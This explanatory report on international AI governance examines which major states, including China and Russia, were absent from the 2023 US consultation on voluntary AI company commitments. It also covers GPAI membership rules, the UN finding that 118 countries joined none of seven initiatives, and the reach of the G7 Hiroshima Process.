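# China, Russia and other major states in international AI governance: who was left out of the 2023 coalition and what followed

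## What was the 2023 coalition of partners, and which major states were missing?

International AI governance consists of the principles, agreements and forums through which governments try to set common expectations for artificial intelligence. Little of it is binding, and most of it dates from 2019 or later. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market democracies, adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard for trustworthy AI. Activity increased in 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT brought the technology to the attention of heads of government. Governments have argued ever since about what the rules should contain and who should help write them. China, Russia, several other large economies and most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America were absent from the first American-led round of consultation.

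That round became public on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden met executives from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and announced that they had accepted voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency, which no law enforces. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also lists 20 countries that the administration had "already consulted" on the commitments, and three international forums whose work it wanted the commitments to support. This report uses "the 2023 coalition" as shorthand for those 20 countries and three forums. The administration set up no organisation that day, and a government could appear on the list without having agreed to anything.

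### What the companies promised

The full text behind the fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), contains eight commitments. The most demanding is red-teaming, in which internal and outside testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft and insiders, and to reward outsiders who find flaws. The other four commitments were to add watermarks or similar marks of origin to AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what each significant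 new model can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 named as benchmarks. The commitments therefore concerned only the next generation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

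Enforcement was even weaker. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), no specific outside group had to approve a model before its release, and companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. In the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) found no detail on who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. EPIC, a privacy group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and asked Congress for enforceable rules.

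The Biden administration wanted the commitments to have influence abroad, although all seven companies were American and it arguably had no obligation to consult foreign governments. In the full text, the White House promised to work with allies and partners on an "international code of conduct" for the development and use of AI worldwide. Secretary of State Blinken and Secretary of Commerce Raimondo were more explicit a week later in an opinion article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They wrote that the United States would use the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, to "expand and internationalise these commitments". It therefore mattered which governments had a chance to comment on the companies' promises, since these might become the starting point for rules elsewhere.

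### The 20 countries and the three forums

The 20 countries on the White House list came from every inhabited continent. Seven were in Asia and the Pacific (India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand), five in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) and four in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile). Two were in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates) and two in Africa (Kenya and Nigeria).

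The three forums were quite different from one another:

- The Hiroshima Process is the G7's work, begun in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship, on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- The UK AI Safety Summit was a meeting that Britain was preparing in July and held at Bletchley Park that November.
- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a standing body with India in the chair. Its founders launched it in June 2020, as the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) records, and a state had to adhere to the OECD AI Principles before joining.

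According to the last line of the same paragraph in the fact sheet, the United States was also discussing AI with the United Nations and its member states in various UN forums. China and Russia had seats in those forums, though nothing in the fact sheet suggests that these particular commitments were discussed there.

The White House repeated the list twice that year, each time describing the consultation differently. In September, eight more companies signed up: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed the same 20 countries, but the administration now said it had consulted them "in developing these commitments". That phrase suggests that foreign governments commented while the text could still change, which the July wording had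 left unclear. In October, the White House issued a third fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), alongside a presidential order on AI safety. It added the European Union to the 20 names and described the subject of the consultation as "AI governance frameworks". Because that subject is much wider than the company commitments, the October list should not be read as the July coalition with one new member.

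### What "consulted" involved

The White House did not explain in any of the three fact sheets when the conversations took place, which officials held them, whether foreign governments saw a draft, or whether any comment changed the text. Press reports at the time did not answer these questions either. Bloomberg Government reported only that, according to the White House, the consultation came before the announcement, and O'Brien and Miller wrote of "a number of countries" without naming them. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, which drew on a briefing by a White House official, singled out Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, India and Israel but did not describe how they were consulted. The consultation could have been anything from several rounds of comments on a draft to a courtesy call from an embassy.

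The vagueness led to a reporting error within days. Four days after the announcement, the trade press article *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) reported that there were already "voluntary commitments from" the 20 countries, but only the companies had made commitments. This small error turns a request for comment into a pledge by 20 governments. Similar errors are common in writing about AI diplomacy, so four levels of participation need separate terms.

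| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Someone has asked the government for its view on a text that others own | The 20 countries, on the company commitments of July 2023 |
| Invited | A host has offered the government a seat at a meeting or in a process | The states that Britain asked to Bletchley Park |
| Member | The government belongs to a standing body and has met its entry conditions | India in the Global Partnership on AI |
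| Signatory | The government has put its name to a text | The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks |

A state can hold one of these positions without the others. New Zealand was among the 20 in July 2023 and signed a ministerial statement on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024. Scoop's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* reports that it did not sign the Bletchley Declaration until October 2024, nearly a year after the original signatories. China was not on the July list, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that it supported the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, alongside the United States, Britain and India.

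### How much of the world the list covered

A natural way to identify "major states" is by membership of the G20, the forum of the largest economies. In July 2023 it consisted of 19 countries and the European Union; the African Union joined that September. The administration had consulted 11 of the 18 member countries other than the United States: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It did not name the other seven, which were Argentina, China, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye. It also did not name the European Union as a body in July, although it listed four EU countries individually (France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands).

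The administration consulted all six of America's G7 partners, unsurprisingly, since the G7 was supposed to carry the commitments abroad. Beyond these rich allies, it consulted Brazil and India, two of the five countries then in BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies, but not the other three members, Russia, China and South Africa. Kenya and Nigeria were the only African states consulted, out of 54.

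The selection was uneven within regions, and no obvious rule explains it. In Southeast Asia, the United States consulted the Philippines and Singapore but not Indonesia, which has more than twice their combined population. In Latin America, it consulted Brazil, Chile and Mexico but not Argentina. In the Middle East, it consulted Israel and the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. In Africa, it did not consult South Africa, the continent's only G20 country.

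Population gives another measure. The figures below rest on UN estimates for July 2023, when the world had about 8.09 billion people.

| Group | Population, July 2023 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 million | 4.2% |
| 11 consulted G20 countries | 2,300 million | 28.4% |
| 9 consulted countries outside the G20 | 467 million | 5.8% |
| 7 G20 countries not on the list | 2,078 million | 25.7% |
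| All other countries and territories | 2,904 million | 35.9% |

The 20 consulted countries had 2.77 billion people, or 34% of the world's population, and adding the United States raises the share to 38%. India's 1.44 billion people made up more than half of the 20-country total, and the other 19 countries held 16% of the world's population. The seven missing G20 countries had 2.08 billion people, of whom 1.42 billion were in China, and the remaining six held about 8% of the world's population. How broad the list looks therefore depends on whether one stresses India's inclusion or China's absence.

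Over a third of the world's people live in the countries in the last row, which were neither on the list nor in the G20. They include Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam and Iran, which each had more than 90 million people in 2023. Five of the world's ten most populous countries were missing from the coalition, namely China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Russia. The other five were the United States and four consulted partners (India, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico).

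For rules meant to apply worldwide, it is fair to ask how many people's governments had no chance to comment. But population is a crude measure of a country's ability to build or regulate advanced AI. Singapore, with under six million people, may have had more to contribute to the commitments than many countries twenty times as large. China was the largest absentee by population, and journalists covering that spring's transatlantic talks were already describing it as a growing force in AI.

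### The 118 countries in none of seven initiatives

The July list is one document from one government. A year later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at the wider field. It is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that the UN Secretary-General's office formed in October 2023. The report found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, while seven countries were party to all of them. This count has since become the standard statistic on the subject.

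The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022)
- the G7 Ministers' Statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

The panel counted a country as a party if its government had endorsed the relevant intergovernmental text. A signature by the European Union or the African Union did not count as endorsement by its member countries. Twenty-one countries were party to one initiative, 23 to two, ten to three, seven to four, five to five and two to six.

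The regional split is stark.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| African Group | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific Group | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern European Group | 23 | 1 |
| Western European and Others Group | 29 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten African states had endorsed nothing in the sample, while every state in Western Europe and its associated group had endorsed something. This is strong evidence that participation was lopsided, and no plausible objection to the method would change that, although some features of the count need careful interpretation.

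The sample includes only non-UN initiatives that span several regions. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence therefore left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, and all regional instruments. These are the texts that African, Asian and Latin American governments are most likely to have had a part in. A country with a zero in the count had joined none of the seven initiatives, but it may have taken part in international AI governance in other ways.

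The top of the scale is partly an artefact of the sample. Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven initiatives, and no other country could have been, because one of the seven is the G7's own ministerial statement. The two countries that scored six must therefore have joined every initiative open to them. Without the G7 statement, the number of countries in every initiative rises from seven to nine. That is still a very small number, but it points to a narrow core of active states, whereas the original finding was close to true by definition. The figure of 118 stays the same, because every G7 country is also party to the other six initiatives.

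The inclusion of the G20 principles matters more for the large absentees. Every G20 country endorsed them in 2019, so none of the seven G20 states missing from the White House's July list can be among the 118 countries in the UN count. China also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while Russia appears to have endorsed only the G20 text. The July list and the UN count therefore describe two separate absences. One concerns a handful of large states, some of them rivals of the United States, with the means to build their own institutions. The other concerns mostly small or poor countries, for which attending seven sets of negotiations would be a burden even if they were invited. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other, since including China in every initiative would not have reduced the UN count.

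Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, still relies on the count and describes the 118 as "completely absent" from the major initiatives, without the proviso about UN texts. It also cites a 2025 index of AI safety in 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the safety declarations that the index tracked. The two results come from different samples, so they can't show a trend, but the same small group of countries appears in both.

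A list of signatories also doesn't show who convenes the meetings and writes the first draft, which matters to the governments concerned. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which uses "Global Majority" for the countries outside the traditional Western core, finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from them and names Britain, South Korea and France as the recent conveners. It treats India's turn as summit host, and the AI initiatives of Brazil and South Africa during their G20 presidencies, as signs of change. South Africa was one of the seven that the White House had not named.

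### Excluded, or simply not there?

The White House did not mention the missing states or explain their absence. A state could be missing for at least four reasons. The administration may have deliberately excluded it by deciding not to ask its government, but it may also have never considered asking, asked and been turned down, or held talks that it chose not to disclose.

Decent circumstantial evidence suggests that the partners were selected on a political principle. At the end of May 2023, Antony Blinken and his EU counterparts met in Sweden and announced plans for a voluntary AI code of conduct. NDTV reported that they hoped fellow democracies would sign on. Blinken described the code as open to "all like-minded countries", the diplomatic term for governments that see themselves as sharing democratic values or security ties. Blinken and Raimondo came closest to stating a rule in July,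 when they wrote that they wanted AI governance "guided by democratic values and those who embrace them" and warned of AI as a tool of authoritarians. They named no country, but presumably had China and Russia in mind.

However, the principle doesn't explain the whole list well. The list included the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, but left out Argentina, Indonesia and South Africa, which held competitive elections. Security ties don't explain it any better, because the list also left out Türkiye, a NATO ally and founding member of the OECD. In the same article, Blinken and Raimondo called the voices of developing countries "crucial to the global discussion", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out Indonesia, the largest economy in Southeast Asia, and South Africa, by some measures the largest in Africa.

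The European Union was missing from the lists of partners in July and September 2023 and first appeared in October. The United States is very unlikely to have meant to exclude it, because the two were jointly drafting a code of conduct in July. Absence from a list is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a state was left out deliberately.

A less deliberate process could have produced much the same list. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a recurring pattern in which a few like-minded countries launch an AI initiative and then bring in other partners ad hoc. Officials working this way start with the governments they already talk to, then add others for reasons such as regional balance or an embassy's good contacts. Countries such as Indonesia and Argentina can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. The speed of the work in 2023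 would have made this more likely, since the administration went from its first meeting with company chiefs in May to a finished text in July.

The seven absent G20 countries were probably not all missing for the same reason. China and Russia were more likely excluded deliberately, though the evidence is indirect. Both were strategic rivals, neither fit the language about democratic values, and officials listing important governments are unlikely to have forgotten them. Nothing indicates why Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa and Türkiye were absent. Saudi Arabia is harder to place, since monarchy did not prevent its neighbour the United Arab Emirates from being included, and the announcement offers no other clue.

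Of the three forums the White House named, the Global Partnership on AI had the most explicit conditions of entry. Because the conditions were written down, one can check whether a state met them and who could still reject it if it did.

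## How does a country get into the Global Partnership on AI?

A country joins the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) by adhering to the OECD AI Principles, showing a record on responsible AI and winning the consent of every existing member. GPAI has required unanimous consent only since 2024. Before that, it admitted members by a two-thirds vote. The G7 countries had earlier disagreed for two years about whether to create GPAI.

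### From a Canadian and French proposal to 15 founding members

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron proposed the partnership in June 2018 as an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and their governments announced its mandate that December, according to the timeline in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that by January 2020 the project had a new name and the support of every G7 country except the United States.

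Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate work at the OECD. France's digital minister, Cédric O, replied that China was using facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus, and that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want the same model at home.

The United States joined on 28 May 2020, and by then its officials were using the same argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles would counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. In the same interview, published in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), he also said that American negotiators had made sure GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making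 body". The limit on GPAI's scope probably mattered more, because it was a new concession, whereas the French had already raised China while the United States was refusing to join. But the threat from China was a good public justification for an administration that was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, as Kratsios admitted in South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

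GPAI began work on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United States consulted every other founding country except Slovenia in July 2023. In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the members promised to support AI consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's text.

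### India's chairmanship and the merger with the OECD

As chair, India hosted the partnership's ministers in New Delhi twice, in December 2023 and July 2024. *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) reported that all 29 members (28 countries and the EU) adopted a declaration at the December meeting after four hours of talks. They promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and to recruit more widely, especially among low- and middle-income countries.

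GPAI's independence lasted about seven months. The OECD had hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that expired at the end of 2023, and the members had failed to negotiate a replacement. According to the plan that GPAI (2024) approved the following June, they extended the old arrangement by six months and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, which offered them a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger in March, and ministers announced it at the second New Delhi meeting. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) described GPAI after the merger as "just another programme at the OECD", although one in which countries outside the OECD have a say.

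The merger made GPAI larger without making it much more diverse. Sixteen OECD countries, including Chile, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland, became members without applying, which raised the OECD's share from 22 of 28 members to 38 of 44. Joining did become cheaper for poorer countries, because the yearly contribution for those outside the OECD's budget fell from EUR 54,000 to EUR 20,000. But the only two countries to have joined since then, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both rich.

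### Admission, step by step

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out the current procedure. A country first emails the secretariat to express interest. After a preliminary examination, it may or may not receive an application form. The OECD publishes no criteria for this examination, so an unwelcome inquiry from China or Russia could end there, before any member had to take a public position.

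An applicant must then adhere to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the legal instrument that contains the OECD AI Principles. It has two halves. The first consists of five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
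- accountability

The second half advises governments to invest in research, build up data and infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Adherence is a political commitment that creates no legal duty, but governments are expected to try to carry it out, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*.

A country also does not have to be a democracy to adhere to the OECD's Recommendation. According to an OECD report (2024), eight countries outside the organisation had done so by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Freedom House, an American monitoring group, gives Egypt 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and The Irish Times' *Authoritarians, strongmen and dictators* (2026) lists its category as "Not Free". China or Russia could probably accept the content of the Recommendation, but they may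 find it harder to accept that it comes from the OECD, to which neither belongs and which halted Russia's bid for membership.

GPAI used to offer a way round this problem. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) allowed an applicant to endorse the same principles, copied word for word into an annex, without adhering to the OECD's instrument. India, Senegal and Serbia were all members by 2023 but were not among the OECD's adherents, so they must have relied on the annex. The current conditions mention only adherence, so a new applicant has to adhere to an instrument that India, a founder and twice the host, had not adhered to at the time of the first New Delhi meeting.

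The next condition is a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. On the merits, China and Russia would have the most trouble with this condition. To judge earlier applicants, GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) proposed 11 reference metrics. Three were general measures of freedom or democracy (from Freedom House, the V-Dem research project and the Economist Intelligence Unit), and another was an index of AI surveillance worldwide. The same guidance asked governments to describe their laws on digital surveillance and online content restrictions in at most 150 words. The human rights condition still applies after the merger, but the current rules do not mention the metrics, and it is unclear whether members still consult them.

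Two further requirements would not keep out China or Russia. An applicant must be able to nominate people who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work, which both countries could easily do. Under the 2022 terms, experts served as individuals and did not have to be nationals of member countries, so a Chinese researcher could in principle have taken part while the Chinese government stayed outside. The applicant must also commit to annual dues of EUR 20,000, which may matter to a small ministry in a poor country but not to China or Russia.

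Finally, the members decide. Since July 2024 they have had to agree by consensus, so a single member can keep a country out. The older rule, given in GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), was a two-thirds majority. With all 29 members voting, an applicant needed 20 votes, and it took ten opponents to block it. Russia would now need the consent of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and China would need the consent of the United States, whose officials presented GPAI as a check on China when the US joined. Either application seems unlikely to succeed.

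Neither China nor Russia appears to have applied to join. No public record shows a bid from either, but the OECD does not publish applicants' names, so either could have approached it privately. When Science|Business asked about China at the time of the merger, officials did not comment. Kazakhstan, by contrast, announced in February 2025 that it intended to join, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Intends to Join Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, but it is still not on the list of members.

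China and Russia had good reasons not to apply to GPAI. Its terms create no binding rights or obligations and rule out work on national defence. Until the merger, they also let members open a review of any government whose conduct seemed inconsistent with the principles, and expel it by a two-thirds vote. China would have been applying to join a body with little power, where its rivals could review its surveillance policies. Both countries would probably have been refused, but neither seems to have applied, so it would be wrong to say that GPAI rejected them.

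### Who is in, compared with the 2023 list

GPAI now has 46 member countries, and the European Union also takes part. The table compares its members with the countries the United States consulted in July 2023, leaving out the United States.

| | Member of GPAI today | Not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted in July 2023 | 16 countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and Israel | Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates |
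| In the G20 but not consulted | Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa |

Argentina and Türkiye were already GPAI members in July 2023. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* includes them in its pre-merger membership list, along with ten other countries that the White House did not name, such as Spain, Poland and Senegal. The administration therefore cannot have drawn up its list by going through GPAI's members. Their membership also weakens any suggestion that Argentina and Türkiye were left off the White House list for failing a test of values, since both had passed GPAI's test, the only one that existed.

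The four consulted countries outside GPAI may have been absent for ordinary reasons. None was among the eight non-OECD adherents in December 2023, so none had then met the first formal condition for membership. An American official could consult Kenya by phone, but membership requires Kenya's government to adhere to a text, fill in forms and pay every year. Senegal remains the only African member. Indonesia and South Africa, too, may have had other priorities, and nothing indicates that GPAI turned them down.

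### Do values decide? The case of Saudi Arabia

GPAI's members say the partnership is based on values, and in the 2022 terms they grounded it in their "like-mindedness". When ministers met again in New Delhi in February 2026, they welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective, according to GPAI's summary (2026). Saudi Arabia is a hereditary monarchy without national elections. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) rates it "Not Free", along with China and Russia.

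The written conditions for membership are narrower than the "shared democratic values" of the 2020 founding statement, under which Saudi Arabia's admission would make no sense. They concern a government's conduct on AI and do not require it to hold elections. Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025, one of ten countries outside the OECD to have done so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). It has a state data and AI authority that represents it in GPAI, and it can nominate experts. A monarchy can make AI systems safer and more transparent, and members may have thought they would have more influence over Saudi policy with the country inside.

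That defence works for most of the conditions but is weaker on human rights. The Recommendation calls for respect for freedom, privacy and democratic values throughout the life of an AI system, and an applicant's record is supposed to be "grounded in human rights". The ministers' summary does not explain how Saudi Arabia met this condition. Either the members interpreted it generously, or they gave it less weight than the benefits of having a rich, ambitious AI investor as a member.

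No member blocked Saudi Arabia's application. Saudi Arabia is a long-standing American partner, and none of the 46 countries treats it as a rival in AI. China is not an American partner, and some members do treat it as a rival. The members' choices are therefore easier to explain by political acceptability than by values, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody has seen how they would handle a Chinese application. Saudi Arabia's admission does rule out the explanation that China is absent because a country with so little political freedom could not get in.

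Only 16 of the 46 member countries joined by application, and just two of those did so under the current rules. Of the rest, 14 were founders and 16 became members automatically through the merger.

### The G20 principles, which nobody had to join

In June 2019, China and Russia joined the other G20 members in endorsing AI principles that follow the OECD's and keep their language on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Both governments had therefore accepted, at least on paper, the passage that GPAI's founders would treat a year later as the sign of a like-minded state.

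G20 members had to do very little to endorse the principles. They filed no application, paid no dues and had no record examined, and the G20 created no body where other governments could ask how a principle was being applied. Their shared endorsement could still be encouraging, since a forum open to all states could start from words that every large economy has already accepted. But if China, Russia and the United States can all endorse a sentence about democratic values, that sentence probably constrains none of them. The common text may be worth more on safety and accountability, where the principles are less politically loaded.

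GPAI's commitments are no more binding than the G20's, so the practical difference is the work members do together. Its plans in February 2026 included live data on computing capacity and AI investment, a policy toolkit for governments and wider participation in the reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct. China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa have no vote on this work.

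## How far did the G7 Hiroshima Process reach beyond the G7?

The Hiroshima Process gained many supporters outside the G7 but few active participants. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined its Friends Group, whose members promise very little. Organisations in only 11 countries have published reports on how they apply its code of conduct, and none of those organisations is Chinese or Russian.

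### From a summit to a code in five months

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April 2023, with guests including India, Indonesia and Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure, standards* (2023). In May, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI "in an inclusive manner", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The group was to cover problems from copyright to disinformation. The OECD then used contributions from G7 members to write a background study of risks and opportunities, and ministers welcomed it in September.

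On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders approved two texts for developers of advanced AI: a set of 11 guiding principles, and a code of conduct that repeats the principles as actions and explains how to carry them out. In the same statement, the leaders instructed ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies beyond the G7, including in developing economies (G7, 2023). The G7 countries had settled their own texts before they met China at the Bletchley Park summit, which opened two days later.

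On 1 December, ministers combined the work into a "comprehensive policy framework" with four parts: the OECD study, the principles, the code, and joint projects on subjects such as countering disinformation. They also extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy (G7, 2023). In their legal assessment, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa called the framework a promising signal of international alignment, although only the G7 governments had aligned by then.

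### What a developer should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains the full list. The right-hand column below compares it with the eight promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023.

| Action | What the developer should do | Matching promise of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models, with outside testers as well as its own, and reduce the risks found | Red-teaming |
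| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, for example by offering bounties | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| 3 | Publish the abilities, limits and test results of each significant new model | Public reporting |
| 4 | Share information on dangers and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers | Information sharing |
| 5 | Adopt and publish policies for managing risk, and train staff in them | No separate promise |
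| 6 | Protect model weights, algorithms and servers from thieves and insiders | Protection of model weights |
| 7 | Mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible | Watermarking |
| 8 | Research ways to reduce risks to society, safety and security | Research on societal risks |
| 9 | Give priority to problems such as climate change, health and education | Work on climate and cancer |
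| 10 | Help write international technical standards, and use them | No separate promise |
| 11 | Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and copyright | No separate promise |

All eight commitments made by the seven American companies reappear in the G7 code, which adds three more. The code's first action lists much the same dangers for testers to examine, and adds threats to democratic values and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The American plan to spread the commitments through the G7 had largely succeeded within about three months. The seven companies thus had a large influence on the code before most governments had seen it.

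The code is "voluntary guidance", and governments may apply it in different ways. It sets no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. Under the code, developers should not build systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer must decide for itself which risks are substantial. Developers should also respect democracy and avoid undermining democratic values. A Chinese company might find these provisions on democracy awkward to endorse, although its government accepted similar language in the G20 principles of 2019.

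### The Friends Group and what its members promise

Governments outside the G7 can take part through the Friends Group, which Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024. It started with 49 countries and regions. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, Kishida said that the members and Japan would work to implement the principles and the code.

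Most of the first members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group were OECD countries. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined later in 2024, according to the dates in *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025 and gives a full membership list for October of that year. Removing these nine countries from the list leaves the European Union and 48 countries, of which 36 belonged to the OECD and none was African.

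The later members made the group more diverse. In October 2025 it had 57 countries, 20 of them outside the OECD, plus the European Union. Southeast Asia was the most striking success, with eight countries. Africa had only three (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria), though that is two more than in GPAI. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that membership had grown to 66 countries and regions by that meeting, held in Tokyo in March 2026. Peru and Switzerland must be among the newcomers, since both sent ministers. Safin's *Japan noted Kazakhstan's strong potential in the field of AI* reports that Kazakhstan has joined too.

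The October 2025 membership list included 18 of the 20 countries that the United States had consulted in July 2023. The Philippines and Brazil were missing, though Brazil sent an observer to Tokyo. Of the seven G20 countries that the White House had not named, Argentina, Indonesia and Türkiye were members, while China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not.

A country does not have to be a democracy to join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. Its members include Laos and Vietnam, where communist parties rule without opposition, so China's political system cannot explain its absence. Likelier reasons are rivalry with the United States and reluctance to endorse a text that China had no part in writing. Nothing suggests that China asked to join or that Japan turned it away.

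Joining the Friends Group is easy because it commits a state to little. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the members as countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process". They are not signatories to the code, which is addressed to organisations, and they do not have to pass a law or make their companies report.

In March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed a modest one-year action plan of workshops, seminars, training courses with the World Bank, and a study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other frameworks. Thirty-four of the group's 66 members came to Tokyo to discuss the plan, which is entirely voluntary. Only four governments (Japan, Thailand, Singapore and Egypt) are due to lead a project, and companies, international bodies and non-profits lead most of the rest.

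The group still has some value. A ministry writing its first AI policy could learn a lot from a workshop with Singapore's regulator, and countries that use similar terms will find it easier to recognise one another's rules later. But these benefits fall far short of joint control over frontier AI. Japan also has commercial reasons to keep the group going, since its Foreign Ministry lists the global expansion of Japanese AI business among the aims of its AI diplomacy.

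### Who has reported, and who has not

During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to design a way of monitoring the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). After a trial, the OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025, more than 15 months after the leaders approved the code. Companies and other organisations take part by filling in a questionnaire.

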